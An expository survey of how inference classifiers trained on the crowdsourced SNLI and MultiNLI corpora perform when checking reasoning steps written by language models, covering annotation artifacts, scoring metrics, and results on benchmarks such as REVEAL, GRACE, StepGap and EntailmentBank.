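# How inference classifiers trained on crowdsourced sentence pairs perform on machine-generated scientific, clinical and legal reasoning steps

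## Inference classifiers and their use as checkers of reasoning steps

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another that is taken as given (the premise). Most datasets label each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it follows from the premise. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because it cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment. An inference classifier is a model that learns from many labelled pairs and then gives each label a probability for a new pair.

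Researchers built the inference task to test language understanding, but it is now also used to check the reasoning steps that language models write out when they answer questions. A chain of steps can reach a correct answer through a faulty step, and an inference classifier is one way to check each step. Whatever the step relies on becomes the premise, and its conclusion becomes the hypothesis. However, much of the training data for these classifiers comes from SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections of sentence pairs in which crowd workers wrote about photographs and general-interest prose, while the steps to be checked may concern enzymes, patients or indemnity clauses. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called domain shift.

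### How crowd workers made SNLI and MultiNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose worker instructions are the source of the example about dogs in a field. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption they wrote three new ones, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions told them to use only the caption and "what you know about the world", so everyday knowledge was part of entailment from the start. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. Premises average 14.1 words and hypotheses 8.3.

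The photographs also made it clearer when two sentences contradict each other. Two reports of a sinking boat, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic, contradict each other if they describe one event and are neutral if they describe two. Bowman and colleagues led workers to assume a single event by tying both sentences to one scene. They then had four more workers label each of 56,951 pairs and took the majority of the five labels. Individual labels matched the majority 89.0% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was weakest on neutral pairs (0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction), even though the sentences described everyday scenes. This matters for checking reasoning steps, where the task is largely to distinguish what follows from what is merely left open.

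Captions describe little besides concrete scenes. To cover a wider range of text, Williams, Nangia and Bowman, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, a corpus of about 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres of American English. Five genres supply the 392,702 training pairs: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test data: the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and a magazine about language. The "matched" test set covers the training genres, and the "mismatched" set covers the other five. In a procedure similar to SNLI's, 387 workers read premises and wrote three sentences for each, one definitely correct about the situation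 or event described, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect.

Williams and colleagues provided an early measurement of domain shift. Their strongest model trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one, which contains genres absent from training. The change of genre seemed to make almost no difference, though the researchers warned that differences in difficulty between genres could hide a loss. The same model scored only 60.7% on SNLI, where a copy trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. A much simpler model trained on a sample of SNLI scored 73.9% on captions but between 44.4% and 48.1% on the ten MultiNLI genres, where guessing would score about a third. These models predate the large pretrained ones. A newer classifier trained on both corpora, described in Hugging Face's *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference*, scores 92.38% on the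 SNLI test set and 90.04% on mismatched MultiNLI.

High scores on these test sets overstate what a classifier has learned about inference, because crowdworkers fall into writing habits that a classifier can exploit. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of matched MultiNLI correctly, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Words such as "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, purpose clauses to neutral, and generic words such as "animal" or "outdoors" to entailment. The best full model they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 72.7% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*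 (2019) found that shortcuts from both corpora helped on another dataset, SICK, but that on JOCI the SNLI shortcuts were nearly useless and the MultiNLI ones misleading. Expert authors do not remove the problem either, since Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found similar habits in pairs written by physicians. A classifier used as a checker could therefore mark down a sound conclusion such as "the reaction does not release heat" because it contains "not".

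### From a pair of texts to three probabilities

Modern inference classifiers read the two texts together. The program joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence with a separator between them, and the network can relate every word of the hypothesis to every word of the premise. Sentence Transformers' *Natural Language Inference*, the documentation of a software library for such models, uses the name cross-encoder for this design. The network ends in three raw scores, one per label, which may be any positive or negative numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

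p(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over all three labels

In an invented example, a classifier gives a sentence pair scores of 3.1 for entailment, 0.8 for neutral and −1.2 for contradiction. The exponentials of these scores are 22.2, 2.2 and 0.3, which add up to 24.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label.

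The three probabilities always add up to one, even for a sentence about an unfamiliar enzyme, because the classifier has no fourth label for inputs outside its training. A probability of 0.90 means the label is right nine times in ten only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its labels are correct.

### Turning a generated step into a pair

A generated step is one inference written by a language model, with stated or implied premises and a conclusion. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) checks a step by splitting it into small claims, sorting these into premises and a conclusion, and joining the premises into one text. A published classifier, with no training on the new material, then estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. Neutral conclusions get a low score by design, because an invented fact is usually neutral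 to the premises rather than contradictory. A separate score measures whether the conclusion contradicts anything in the question or the earlier steps. The whole chain gets the score of its weakest step.

To accept or reject a step, the user compares its entailment probability with a threshold, commonly 0.5. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied this threshold to the scores of prompted language models in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* A threshold of 0.5 is stricter than accepting every step whose most likely label is entailment. For example, a step with probabilities of 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction has entailment as its most likely label but falls below the threshold.

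One of the examples from Prasad and colleagues shows how much depends on the premises. Asked what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth, a model wrote that gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

| Premise given to the classifier | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity causes orbits. | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 | reject |
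| Gravity causes orbits. The Moon orbits Earth. | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 | accept |

The conclusion is true in both rows, and only its support differs, because the step as written leaves out the fact that the Moon orbits Earth. With a threshold of 0.95, the classifier would reject both versions.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) puts the same idea in general form. Its entailment model takes a list of claims as premise and a single claim as hypothesis, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The paper distinguishes "not entailed" from "false". Sarah's putting on running shoes does not entail that she lives in Philadelphia, but she may well live there. A false step can also be entailed by the steps before it. If an earlier step has wrongly derived 5x = 9x − 20, the next step can validly conclude that x = 5, and a checker that accepts the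 faulty equation as a premise will approve that conclusion. The paper's method therefore includes each earlier step among the premises with a probability equal to that step's own entailment score, repeats this random selection many times and averages the results.

Other systems use a language model to find the premises. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) prompts GPT-5 to identify the earlier steps that a given step directly relies on. When no earlier step contains the needed support, *VeriCoT* (2025) uses a language model to propose the missing premises, either from the source text ("Charlie is Bob's son") or from common sense ("a father is a parent"), and discards any that conflict with what the chain has already established. Both approaches repair the input before the check but add a new source of error. Even the simpler task of splitting a step affects the results. When Prasad and colleagues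 replaced their automatic split with a reference split on EntailmentBank, a set of school-science proofs, the correlation between the entailment score and the presence of invented content rose from 0.71 to 0.89. Both runs used the same classifier, so a checker's poor results can come from how the steps were split rather than from the classifier.

### Scoring a checker on ten steps

Suppose that people have judged ten generated steps and found seven valid and three invalid. A checker accepts six of them:

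| | Valid steps | Invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | 1 |
| Rejected | 2 | 2 |

Precision is the share of accepted steps that are valid, here 5 out of 6, or 0.83. Recall is the share of valid steps that the checker accepts, here 5 out of 7, or 0.71. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. If a higher threshold made the checker reject the invalid step and two of the valid ones it had accepted, precision would rise to 1.00 and recall would fall to 0.43.

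F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.77 for the valid steps in the table. For the invalid steps, precision is 2 out of 4 and recall is 2 out of 3, so F1 is 0.57. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, 0.67. It distinguishes the checker in the table from a useless one that accepts every step. Both are right on seven steps out of ten, but the useless checker has an F1 of zero on invalid steps and a macro-F1 of only 0.41. Sanyal and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the labels in their test data were unevenly distributed.

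### Four differences between the corpora and generated steps

Crowdsourced pairs and specialist reasoning steps differ most visibly in subject and vocabulary. In many SNLI pairs, a premise that mentions a dog supports a hypothesis that mentions an animal. The step from "the patient received furosemide" to "the patient received a diuretic" has the same logical form, but a classifier can recognise it only if the drug appeared in its training data, most likely in the general text used to train the underlying language model before the labelled pairs were introduced. MultiNLI is broader than SNLI, but Williams and colleagues removed from its sources the mathematical formulae, bibliographic references and lists that are common in scientific and legal reasoning.

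Authorship also matters, though machine-written text is not always harder for these classifiers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a model trained on SNLI that saw only the hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, against 72% of SNLI's own, which suggests that GPT-4 shares the crowd workers' habits in a stronger form. But GPT-4 was writing hypotheses for an inference dataset, not reasoning steps. A crowd worker writes a false sentence on purpose and tends to make it plainly false, for example by replacing a field with a couch. When a language model makes a mistake partway through an argument, it writes the faulty step in the same confident tone as the sound ones. You et al. describe a solution that changes a fraction from the problem, 2/5, to 3/5 in an otherwise faithful sentence.

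The length of the text, the number of premises and the knowledge left unstated also matter. SNLI and MultiNLI mostly pair one short premise with one short hypothesis. In one example from Sanyal and colleagues, a long sentence about the film *Joe* lists its director, producers and writer and mentions Larry Brown's 1991 novel near the end, and the hypothesis is that *Joe* was a book before it was a film. A classifier has to find the relevant clause and ignore the rest. Sanyal and colleagues also distinguish missing knowledge that a model could supply, such as the fact that plants use energy to make food, from knowledge it could not, such as the fact that Dan in a particular story is 72. A good checker would accept a step that leaves out the first kind and reject one that depends on the second. Classifiers are not instructed to make that distinction, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that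 their scores may not suit inferences that rest on a lot of implicit knowledge.

The choice of premises can strongly affect a checker's performance, and more context helps only if the model can use it. You and colleagues compared two versions of the same check with GPT-4o-mini, one that used only the original problem as the premise and one that added all earlier steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning steps, adding the earlier steps raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.60. With the smaller model Qwen3-4B on another benchmark, DeltaBench, it lowered F1 from 0.58 to 0.51.

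Finally, the same label may mean different things in different datasets, and the set of labels may differ too. Sadat and Caragea (2022), in *SCINLI*, drew sentence pairs from research papers on language technology and added a label, reasoning, for pairs in which the first sentence gives the grounds for the second. In one such pair, the first sentence says that an existing corpus has too few corrected versions of each sentence for a fair evaluation, and the second says that the paper's own corpus has several. A scientist would accept a "thus" between them, but under the SNLI instructions the pair would be neutral, because the flaw in the old corpus doesn't establish what anyone did about it. SCINLI's entailment label also covers pairs in which the second sentence makes the first more specific, which SNLI workers would often have called neutral. Sanyal and colleagues instead merge neutral and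 contradiction into a single label, "not support". This suits a checker that only accepts or rejects steps, but it hides whether a rejected step was unsupported or wrong.

A clinical or legal test usually changes several of these four things at once, so a drop in accuracy is not enough to identify which one mattered. The later sections examine which of them caused the drop in each case.

Most current classifiers are trained on more than SNLI and MultiNLI. Three common additions are FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia; Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which people wrote hypotheses that existing models got wrong; and WANLI. To build WANLI, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write new pairs modelled on difficult MultiNLI examples and had crowd workers revise and label them, which yielded 107,885 pairs. A model trained on WANLI alone beat one trained on the much larger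 MultiNLI on all eight outside test sets they tried, including by 9% on ANLI, so the choice of training data can change results considerably.

According to GitCode's *DeBERTa-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli*, one of Moritz Laurer's classifiers was trained on 885,242 pairs from five datasets, which exclude SNLI because of quality problems. The classifier in Hugging Face's *deberta-v3-large-snli_mnli_fever_anli_R1_R2_R3-nli* was trained on SNLI too, but with the three rounds of ANLI weighted ten to twenty times as heavily. Model names don't reliably indicate the training data. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli*, for example, describes a model trained only on MultiNLI. Few published tests therefore isolate what a classifier learned from SNLI and MultiNLI, and a classifier trained only on those two corpora would probably show a larger drop in performance than a mixed one.

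## Steps in chain-of-thought answers to general-knowledge questions

In a chain-of-thought answer, a language model writes out its reasoning sentence by sentence before giving a conclusion. When the questions concern sports, celebrities or household quantities, the vocabulary is close to that of SNLI and MultiNLI, but the text is machine-written and takes the form of an argument. Testing classifiers on these answers therefore helps separate the effect of an unfamiliar subject from the effects of authorship and form. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) introduced REVEAL, a benchmark of human-labelled steps from such answers, and tested an inference classifier and several large language models on it.

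### Attribution steps and logic steps

The questions in REVEAL come from four datasets. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that need unstated background knowledge, and MuSiQue has questions that link two facts. Sports Understanding has questions about whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and Fermi has questions that call for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models from 2022 and 2023 generated the answers: Flan-PaLM-540B, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2-20B. The main part of the benchmark has 704 questions, 1,002 answers and 3,360 steps, where each sentence counts as one step.

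An attribution step brings in a fact that needs checking against an outside source, while a logic step draws an inference from the question or from earlier steps. About 1% of steps do both. In the pilot phase, a model was asked whether a black widow would have use for peaches. It wrote "A black widow is a spider", which is an attribution step, and added that peaches are a fruit. It then concluded that a black widow would have use for peaches, which is an incorrect logic step because the two facts don't support it. A classifier would take a Wikipedia paragraph as its premise when checking the sentence about spiders, and the two earlier sentences when checking the conclusion.

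Annotators judged each logic step as if every outside fact in the answer were true. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, an answer gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the stated numbers. Logic steps after an incorrect logic step have no logic label.

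For each attribution step, a search program retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs, and annotators read them in turn until one supported or contradicted the step. This produced 3,502 step-paragraph pairs, with paragraphs averaging 103 words. Of the attribution steps, 43.8% had full support and 38.6% had none. Researchers examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 19 were false. For 13 of the other 21, the evidence was relevant but supported the step only when combined with extra knowledge, such as the fact that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery.

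Five annotators labelled each item. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.49 on attribution and 0.46 on logic. Agreement on SNLI's labels was higher, at 0.60 to 0.77, although the two projects used different statistics. Jacovi and colleagues put 18% of the answers in a separate set because each had at least one step on which fewer than three annotators agreed. Of the disputed logic steps, 42% involved calculations or unit conversions. The tests used only the remaining answers, so the scores describe the clearer cases.

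### Results of the T5 classifier

The inference classifier was an off-the-shelf T5 model with 11 billion parameters, while the language models received a prompt with up to eight worked examples of each task. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. The last row follows from the class balance that the paper reports.

| System | Attribution, two labels | Attribution, three labels | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
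| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Always the most common label | 43.2 | 27.5 | 44.4 |

On two-label attribution, which asks only whether the paragraph fully supports the step, the T5 classifier beat every other system, including one about fifty times its size. But the task was similar to some of the classifier's training data. Besides the crowdsourced SNLI and MultiNLI, it was trained on two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and the Wikipedia-based FEVER. Its score therefore doesn't show how well a classifier trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI would do.

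The three-label version separates contradictions from steps that the paragraph neither supports nor contradicts. The published classifier has only two outputs, entailment and no entailment, according to its Hugging Face page, *t5 xxl true nli mixture*. A classifier that never predicts contradiction has an F1 of zero on that class. Even if it made no other mistakes, its macro-F1 would be about 65 on REVEAL, where 6% of pairs are contradictions. Much of the drop to 55.0 may therefore come from the missing label rather than from difficulty with the steps. PaLM-2-L scored 70.7, which is above 65, so it must have labelled some contradictions correctly.

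On logic, the T5 classifier did little better than a checker that always answers "correct". If 80% of the steps are correct, such a checker gets an F1 of 89 on correct steps and zero on incorrect ones. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 44, three points below the classifier's.

However, the classifier mostly made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct steps. Its F1 was 57.6 on correct steps and 37.1 on incorrect ones. With an 80:20 balance of correct to incorrect steps, these scores imply that it rejected about 57% of the correct steps and 75% of the incorrect ones. GPT-3 leaned towards acceptance, with an F1 of 86.7 on correct steps and 32.2 on incorrect ones. PaLM-2-L did better on both, with 90.3 and 64.9.

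The paper gives the share of logic steps that are correct as 80% with the results and 87.5% in the dataset description, but its counts (1,063 of 1,250) give 85%. If the share were 85% or 87.5%, always answering "correct" would score 46 or 47, almost the same as the classifier. But the classifier's two F1 scores are impossible if 87.5% of the steps were correct, so the true share in the test was probably closer to 80%.

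Checking individual steps still improved the language models' results. PaLM-2-L had a macro-F1 of 61.9 when it gave a single verdict on a whole answer, and 76.4 when the researchers combined its verdicts on the separate steps.

### Possible reasons for the failure on logic

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims "does not generalize to out-of-domain complex logical structures". In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of methods for checking reasoning, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) similarly doubt that off-the-shelf classifiers can judge whether a step follows from earlier ones, which is how Prasad and colleagues use them in ReCEval. Their doubt rests on the same REVEAL scores, so it isn't independent evidence.

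The results show that machine authorship alone does not make a classifier fail. The same three language models wrote the attribution steps and the logic steps, often within a single answer, and the T5 classifier handled the attribution steps well. The form of the inference is a more likely explanation for its weaker results on logic steps. Checking an attribution step mostly means finding a passage with the same meaning, while checking a logic step often means combining several short statements. But the source of the premises also differs, since people wrote the Wikipedia passages used to check attribution steps and a language model wrote the premises of the logic steps. REVEAL has no human-written chains of reasoning that would separate the effect of the inference's form from that of the premise's source.

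The label's meaning may also have changed. The paper defines a logic step as correct if it can be inferred from the previous steps, but annotators answered a questionnaire on whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps", which is a weaker requirement than entailment. A step that relies on unstated common sense can be consistent with the previous steps and still be neutral by SNLI's rules. A classifier that applied the SNLI standard would therefore reject many steps that annotators had accepted, which is the pattern in the results.

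Another possible cause is a missing question. The task is to judge a step against the question and the earlier steps, but the published prompt for logic includes only the earlier steps. In one pilot example, the question is whether "Yoan Moncada beat the buzzer" is a plausible sentence. The answer notes that Moncada plays baseball and that beating the buzzer belongs to basketball, and ends with "So the answer is no." Without the question, that conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. If the T5 classifier received the same input, rejecting such steps was reasonable. The language models, unlike the classifier, were given worked examples from which they could learn that these conclusions count as correct.

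The 30-point gap between the T5 classifier and PaLM-2-L therefore reflects more than the difficulty of the logic. It would have been fairer to fine-tune the classifier on some labelled logic steps, or at least to adjust its threshold. Macro-F1 at a single threshold cannot distinguish a classifier that ranks steps poorly from one that ranks valid steps above invalid ones but whose threshold is too high. Jacovi and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not rule out others.

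### Later results on attribution and inference

Most later scores on REVEAL cover only attribution. *MiniCheck* (2024) included the dataset in LLM-AggreFact, a collection of documents and claims with human labels. The usual measure there is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. On the REVEAL part, *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 83.8% for Claude 3 Opus and 89.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports 90.6% for a system that combines two readers and 90.8% for one of those readers alone. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), scores without worked examples ranged from 86.0 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B to 94.4 for o3-mini.

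Small specialised checkers have remained competitive with large language models on attribution. Wizwand's leaderboard *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL* lists January 2026 results with a macro-F1 of 93.7 for GPT-5, compared with 92.2 for AlignScore-large and 91 for MiniCheck, both specialised checkers. Differences in samples and measures make it risky to rank systems across these sources. None of these evaluations repeats the logic test.

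*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a newer benchmark of 437 answers with 2,044 human-labelled steps, gives some indication of how current models handle inference. The models that wrote these answers were given the source documents, so an unsupported step is the model's own error, whereas in REVEAL it may come from a failed search. The "grounding" track covers questions that link facts from Wikipedia, and the "inference" track covers logic questions from admissions and civil-service exams. The table averages the step-level F1 scores over the two datasets in each track.

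| Checker | Grounding | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 77.3 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |

The small model was much weaker on inference than on grounding, as the T5 classifier had been. Fine-tuning on 29,612 steps, labelled by a vote of three language models, raised its inference score by 25 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no weaker on inference than on grounding, so the difficulty is not inherent in the task. Both are generative language models, and a classifier might gain less from the same training. Pham and colleagues chose test answers on which language models disagreed, so the scores are lower than they would be on typical answers. Errors are rarer in the inference track (about 30% of steps, against 44% to 49%), which could explain part of the small model's weakness there.

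### StepGap: a classifier combined with a language model

Another approach is to leave the reading to a language model and use the classifier only for a narrow comparison of two texts. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, tested this on answers by a model that searches for evidence as it reasons. Their checker has five stages:

- **Stage A:** GPT-4.1-mini checks that the step concerns the right entity and relation.
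- **Stage B:** If the step says that something cannot be determined, GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the evidence justifies this.
- **Stage C:** GPT-4.1-mini checks that the evidence concerns the right entity and looks for a short supporting quotation.
- **Stage D:** An inference classifier takes the quotation as premise and the step's claim as hypothesis. A neutral result means that a link is missing, and a contradiction means that the claim conflicts with the evidence.
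- **Stage E:** If a final answer has no supporting quotation, the classifier compares it with evidence from earlier steps, one passage at a time.

The test set has 82 questions and 181 steps. Human annotators found a gap in the evidence for 59% of the steps, and F1 measures how well a checker finds those gaps. The combined system scored 72.0 (95% confidence interval 65.6 to 77.8). A checker that used GPT-4.1-mini at every stage scored 70.1 (63.5 to 76.2), so the difference is well within the margin of error. The classifier alone, which compared each claim with the full evidence, scored 61.7.

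None of these scores is impressive, because a checker that flagged every step would reach an F1 of about 74. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that F1 can mislead here and also report balanced accuracies of 60.6% for the combined system and 44.4% for the language model alone. But these figures don't match the precision and recall in the same table, which imply balanced accuracies of about 65% and 63%. Corrected for chance, the combined system's agreement with the human labels was only 0.284, compared with 0.704 between the two annotators.

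The main argument for the combined system is that all its stages contribute. Its F1 fell to 63.5 without stage A and to 67.6 without stage E. When the researchers removed parts of the language-model checker, three of the four removals raised F1 slightly, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, which they interpret as a sign that the parts had been hiding one another's errors. This evidence is weak because they tested the removal of only two of the five stages, and changes of one or two points mean little with 181 steps. The precision, recall and F1 for the version without stage A are also identical to those for one of the reduced language-model checkers, which may be a copying error. Only the removal of stage E tests the classifier's contribution, and the resulting 4.4-point drop is also within the margin of error.

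One example shows an advantage and a risk of giving the classifier only the quotation and the claim. The question was how many passengers the airline operating in Whitehorse, Yukon, handled in 2012, and the quoted evidence gave 294,000 as the number handled by the terminal. The language model rejected the step because a terminal is not an airline. The classifier accepted it, matching the human label. But the quotation supports the claim only because a single commercial airline serves the terminal, a fact that was not in the classifier's input. The same leniency probably contributed to the system's most common type of missed error, in which the evidence was less specific than the question required, such as a year instead of a full date of birth. This type accounted for 6 of the 13 misses that the researchers examined.

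False alarms often came from comparison questions, such as which of two people died later. The answer depends on two dates in different steps, but the classifier takes one piece of evidence at a time and often returns neutral. A language model could combine the two dates into one premise, but the classifier would still have to compare them.

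## Proof steps for school-science questions

School-science questions fall between general knowledge and specialist material, because they involve technical terms and rules but use short sentences and facts most adults know. Researchers have tested inference classifiers both on facts that people wrote for these questions and on proof steps that language models wrote. Together, these tests help to show whether classifiers struggle to combine several statements or have trouble with something particular to machine-written steps, a question REVEAL left open.

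### Entailment trees and EntailmentBank

An entailment tree is a proof written in ordinary sentences. Its leaves are known facts. Two or more of them together entail an intermediate conclusion, which may combine with other facts or conclusions until the proof reaches the hypothesis at the root. The hypothesis is a question and its answer, rewritten as a single statement. In one step, for example, the rule that reflective objects reflect light and the fact that a mirror is a reflective object together entail that a mirror reflects light.

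*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 of these trees with 5,881 steps in total. The questions come from ARC, a collection of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. Three trained student annotators built the trees from an existing list of science facts, adding their own where necessary, and a different annotator reviewed each step. A tree took about 20 minutes. Each step had to be something that "a person would typically infer", and the annotators tried to include everything a young child would need to know. The trees therefore contain facts that most writers would leave out, such as "a hemisphere of earth is a kind of place".

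Unstated knowledge complicates other tests, but EntailmentBank's proof steps make much of it explicit. All of these steps are valid, however, so testing a checker also requires invalid steps from another source. Researchers have obtained them by deleting facts, by having a model try to prove false answers, and by collecting a model's failed attempts to prove true ones. The choice of method affects the scores considerably.

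### Human-written facts with some missing

Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, made invalid examples by deletion. They took the 340 test hypotheses of EntailmentBank, each with the facts at the leaves of its tree (4.5 on average) and enough distracting facts to bring the total to 25. A checker saw each hypothesis with four different sets of facts:

- **Complete:** all the needed facts and nothing else.
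- **Redundant:** all the needed facts plus some distractors.
- **Incomplete:** only some of the needed facts.
- **Irrelevant:** a random selection that includes at least one distractor and lacks at least one needed fact.

The checker should accept the complete and redundant sets and reject the others. For example, the hypothesis that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer needs three facts: the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, a hemisphere of the earth is a place, and a place in summer has the most sunlight. Given only the first fact, an off-the-shelf classifier rejected the hypothesis, while Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted it.

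The table shows the percentage of sets each checker judged correctly and its F1 on valid sets. The last row is calculated from the even split between valid and invalid sets.

| Checker | Complete | Redundant | Incomplete | Irrelevant | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier, xlarge | 87.1 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| DeBERTa classifier, xxlarge | 76.8 | 75.9 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 81.2 |
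| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 84.1 | 67.9 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 97.1 | 34.4 | 54.4 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9 | 95.9 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 71.3 |
| Accept everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |

The smaller classifier had the highest F1 of all the systems, including six language models. GPT-4o accepted almost every valid set but also about two thirds of the incomplete ones. Cheng and colleagues think language models fill the gaps from their own knowledge. GPT-4o's results on three other sources with less familiar facts support this, since it recognised 75% to 85% of the incomplete sets there.

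Prompting GPT-4o to check the evidence for relevance, completeness and redundancy before answering closed part of the gap, raising its accuracy on incomplete sets to 62.9% and its F1 to 81.4. Its accuracy on complete sets fell to 88.2%, so the prompt mostly made it stricter.

Some of GPT-4o's errors are also debatable. A set counts as incomplete if any leaf of the tree is missing, however obvious. The argument about summer sunlight would still convince most adults without the fact that a hemisphere is a place, but a checker that fills in that fact and accepts the argument is marked wrong. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to know how many of the incomplete sets are like this.

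On EntailmentBank, the classifiers had to combine four or five facts, often across several steps of a tree, and mostly succeeded. They can therefore combine statements, at least when the statements are short and nothing is left out. The T5 classifier failed on REVEAL's logic steps, which often combine several statements, but the need to combine them may not fully explain that failure.

However, a classifier may be able to score well without evaluating the inference. EntailmentBank's facts repeat the same terms from one sentence to the next, so deleting a fact often deletes the only mention of something in the hypothesis. If the hypothesis mentions summer and none of the remaining premises do, the classifier could reject the set on that basis alone.

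Cheng and colleagues name the networks they used as classifiers, DeBERTa xlarge and DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge, but not the training data. Microsoft has published versions of both that it fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and these are the most likely candidates. If Cheng and colleagues used them, the results are good evidence that training on crowdsourced pairs carries over to school science.

The success did not extend to all sources in the benchmark. The next table shows the smaller classifier's results by source. Length is the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) in one piece of needed evidence.

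| Source | Length | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 9.5 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 76.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.4 | 91.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| WiCE | 21.7 | 96.5 | 53.3 | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| MuSiQue | 110.2 | 88.5 | 48.7 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

WiCE pairs real sentences from Wikipedia with evidence for them, such as a news report on an election. The classifier rejected almost half of the claims that the evidence supported, and the larger classifier rejected 56%. When they accepted a claim, they were right about 97% of the time. The length of the evidence alone can't explain the low recall, since HotpotQA's evidence is longer and recall there was 80.7%. A likelier reason is that nobody wrote the WiCE claims and evidence to fit together, so a classifier has to match different wordings of the same fact. Because precision was so high, a lower threshold would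 probably have recovered many of the lost claims with little loss of precision.

Some MuSiQue labels may be wrong. One hypothesis labelled as supported is that Honda, Toyota and Nissan opened American assembly plants in 1981. The evidence dates the plants to a decade after the 1973 oil crisis and mentions 1981 only as the year of the export restraints that affected the three companies. A checker that rejected the hypothesis for this reason would have lower recall. GPT-4o's recall on MuSiQue was 49.8%, almost as low as the classifier's.

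### Steps written by ChatGPT and GPT-4

A language model's bad step usually lacks the visible gap that deleting a fact leaves, because the model has written premises that look as if they belong together. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) introduces RDTE, a dataset of about 1,000 model-written steps. Given a hypothesis, ChatGPT and GPT-4 proposed two or three premises meant to prove it together, which the paper calls a decomposition. The science split has 267 decompositions for ARC questions, and another 775 are for HotpotQA. The hypotheses include correct answers, statements that came up while proving a correct answer, and the most tempting wrong answers.

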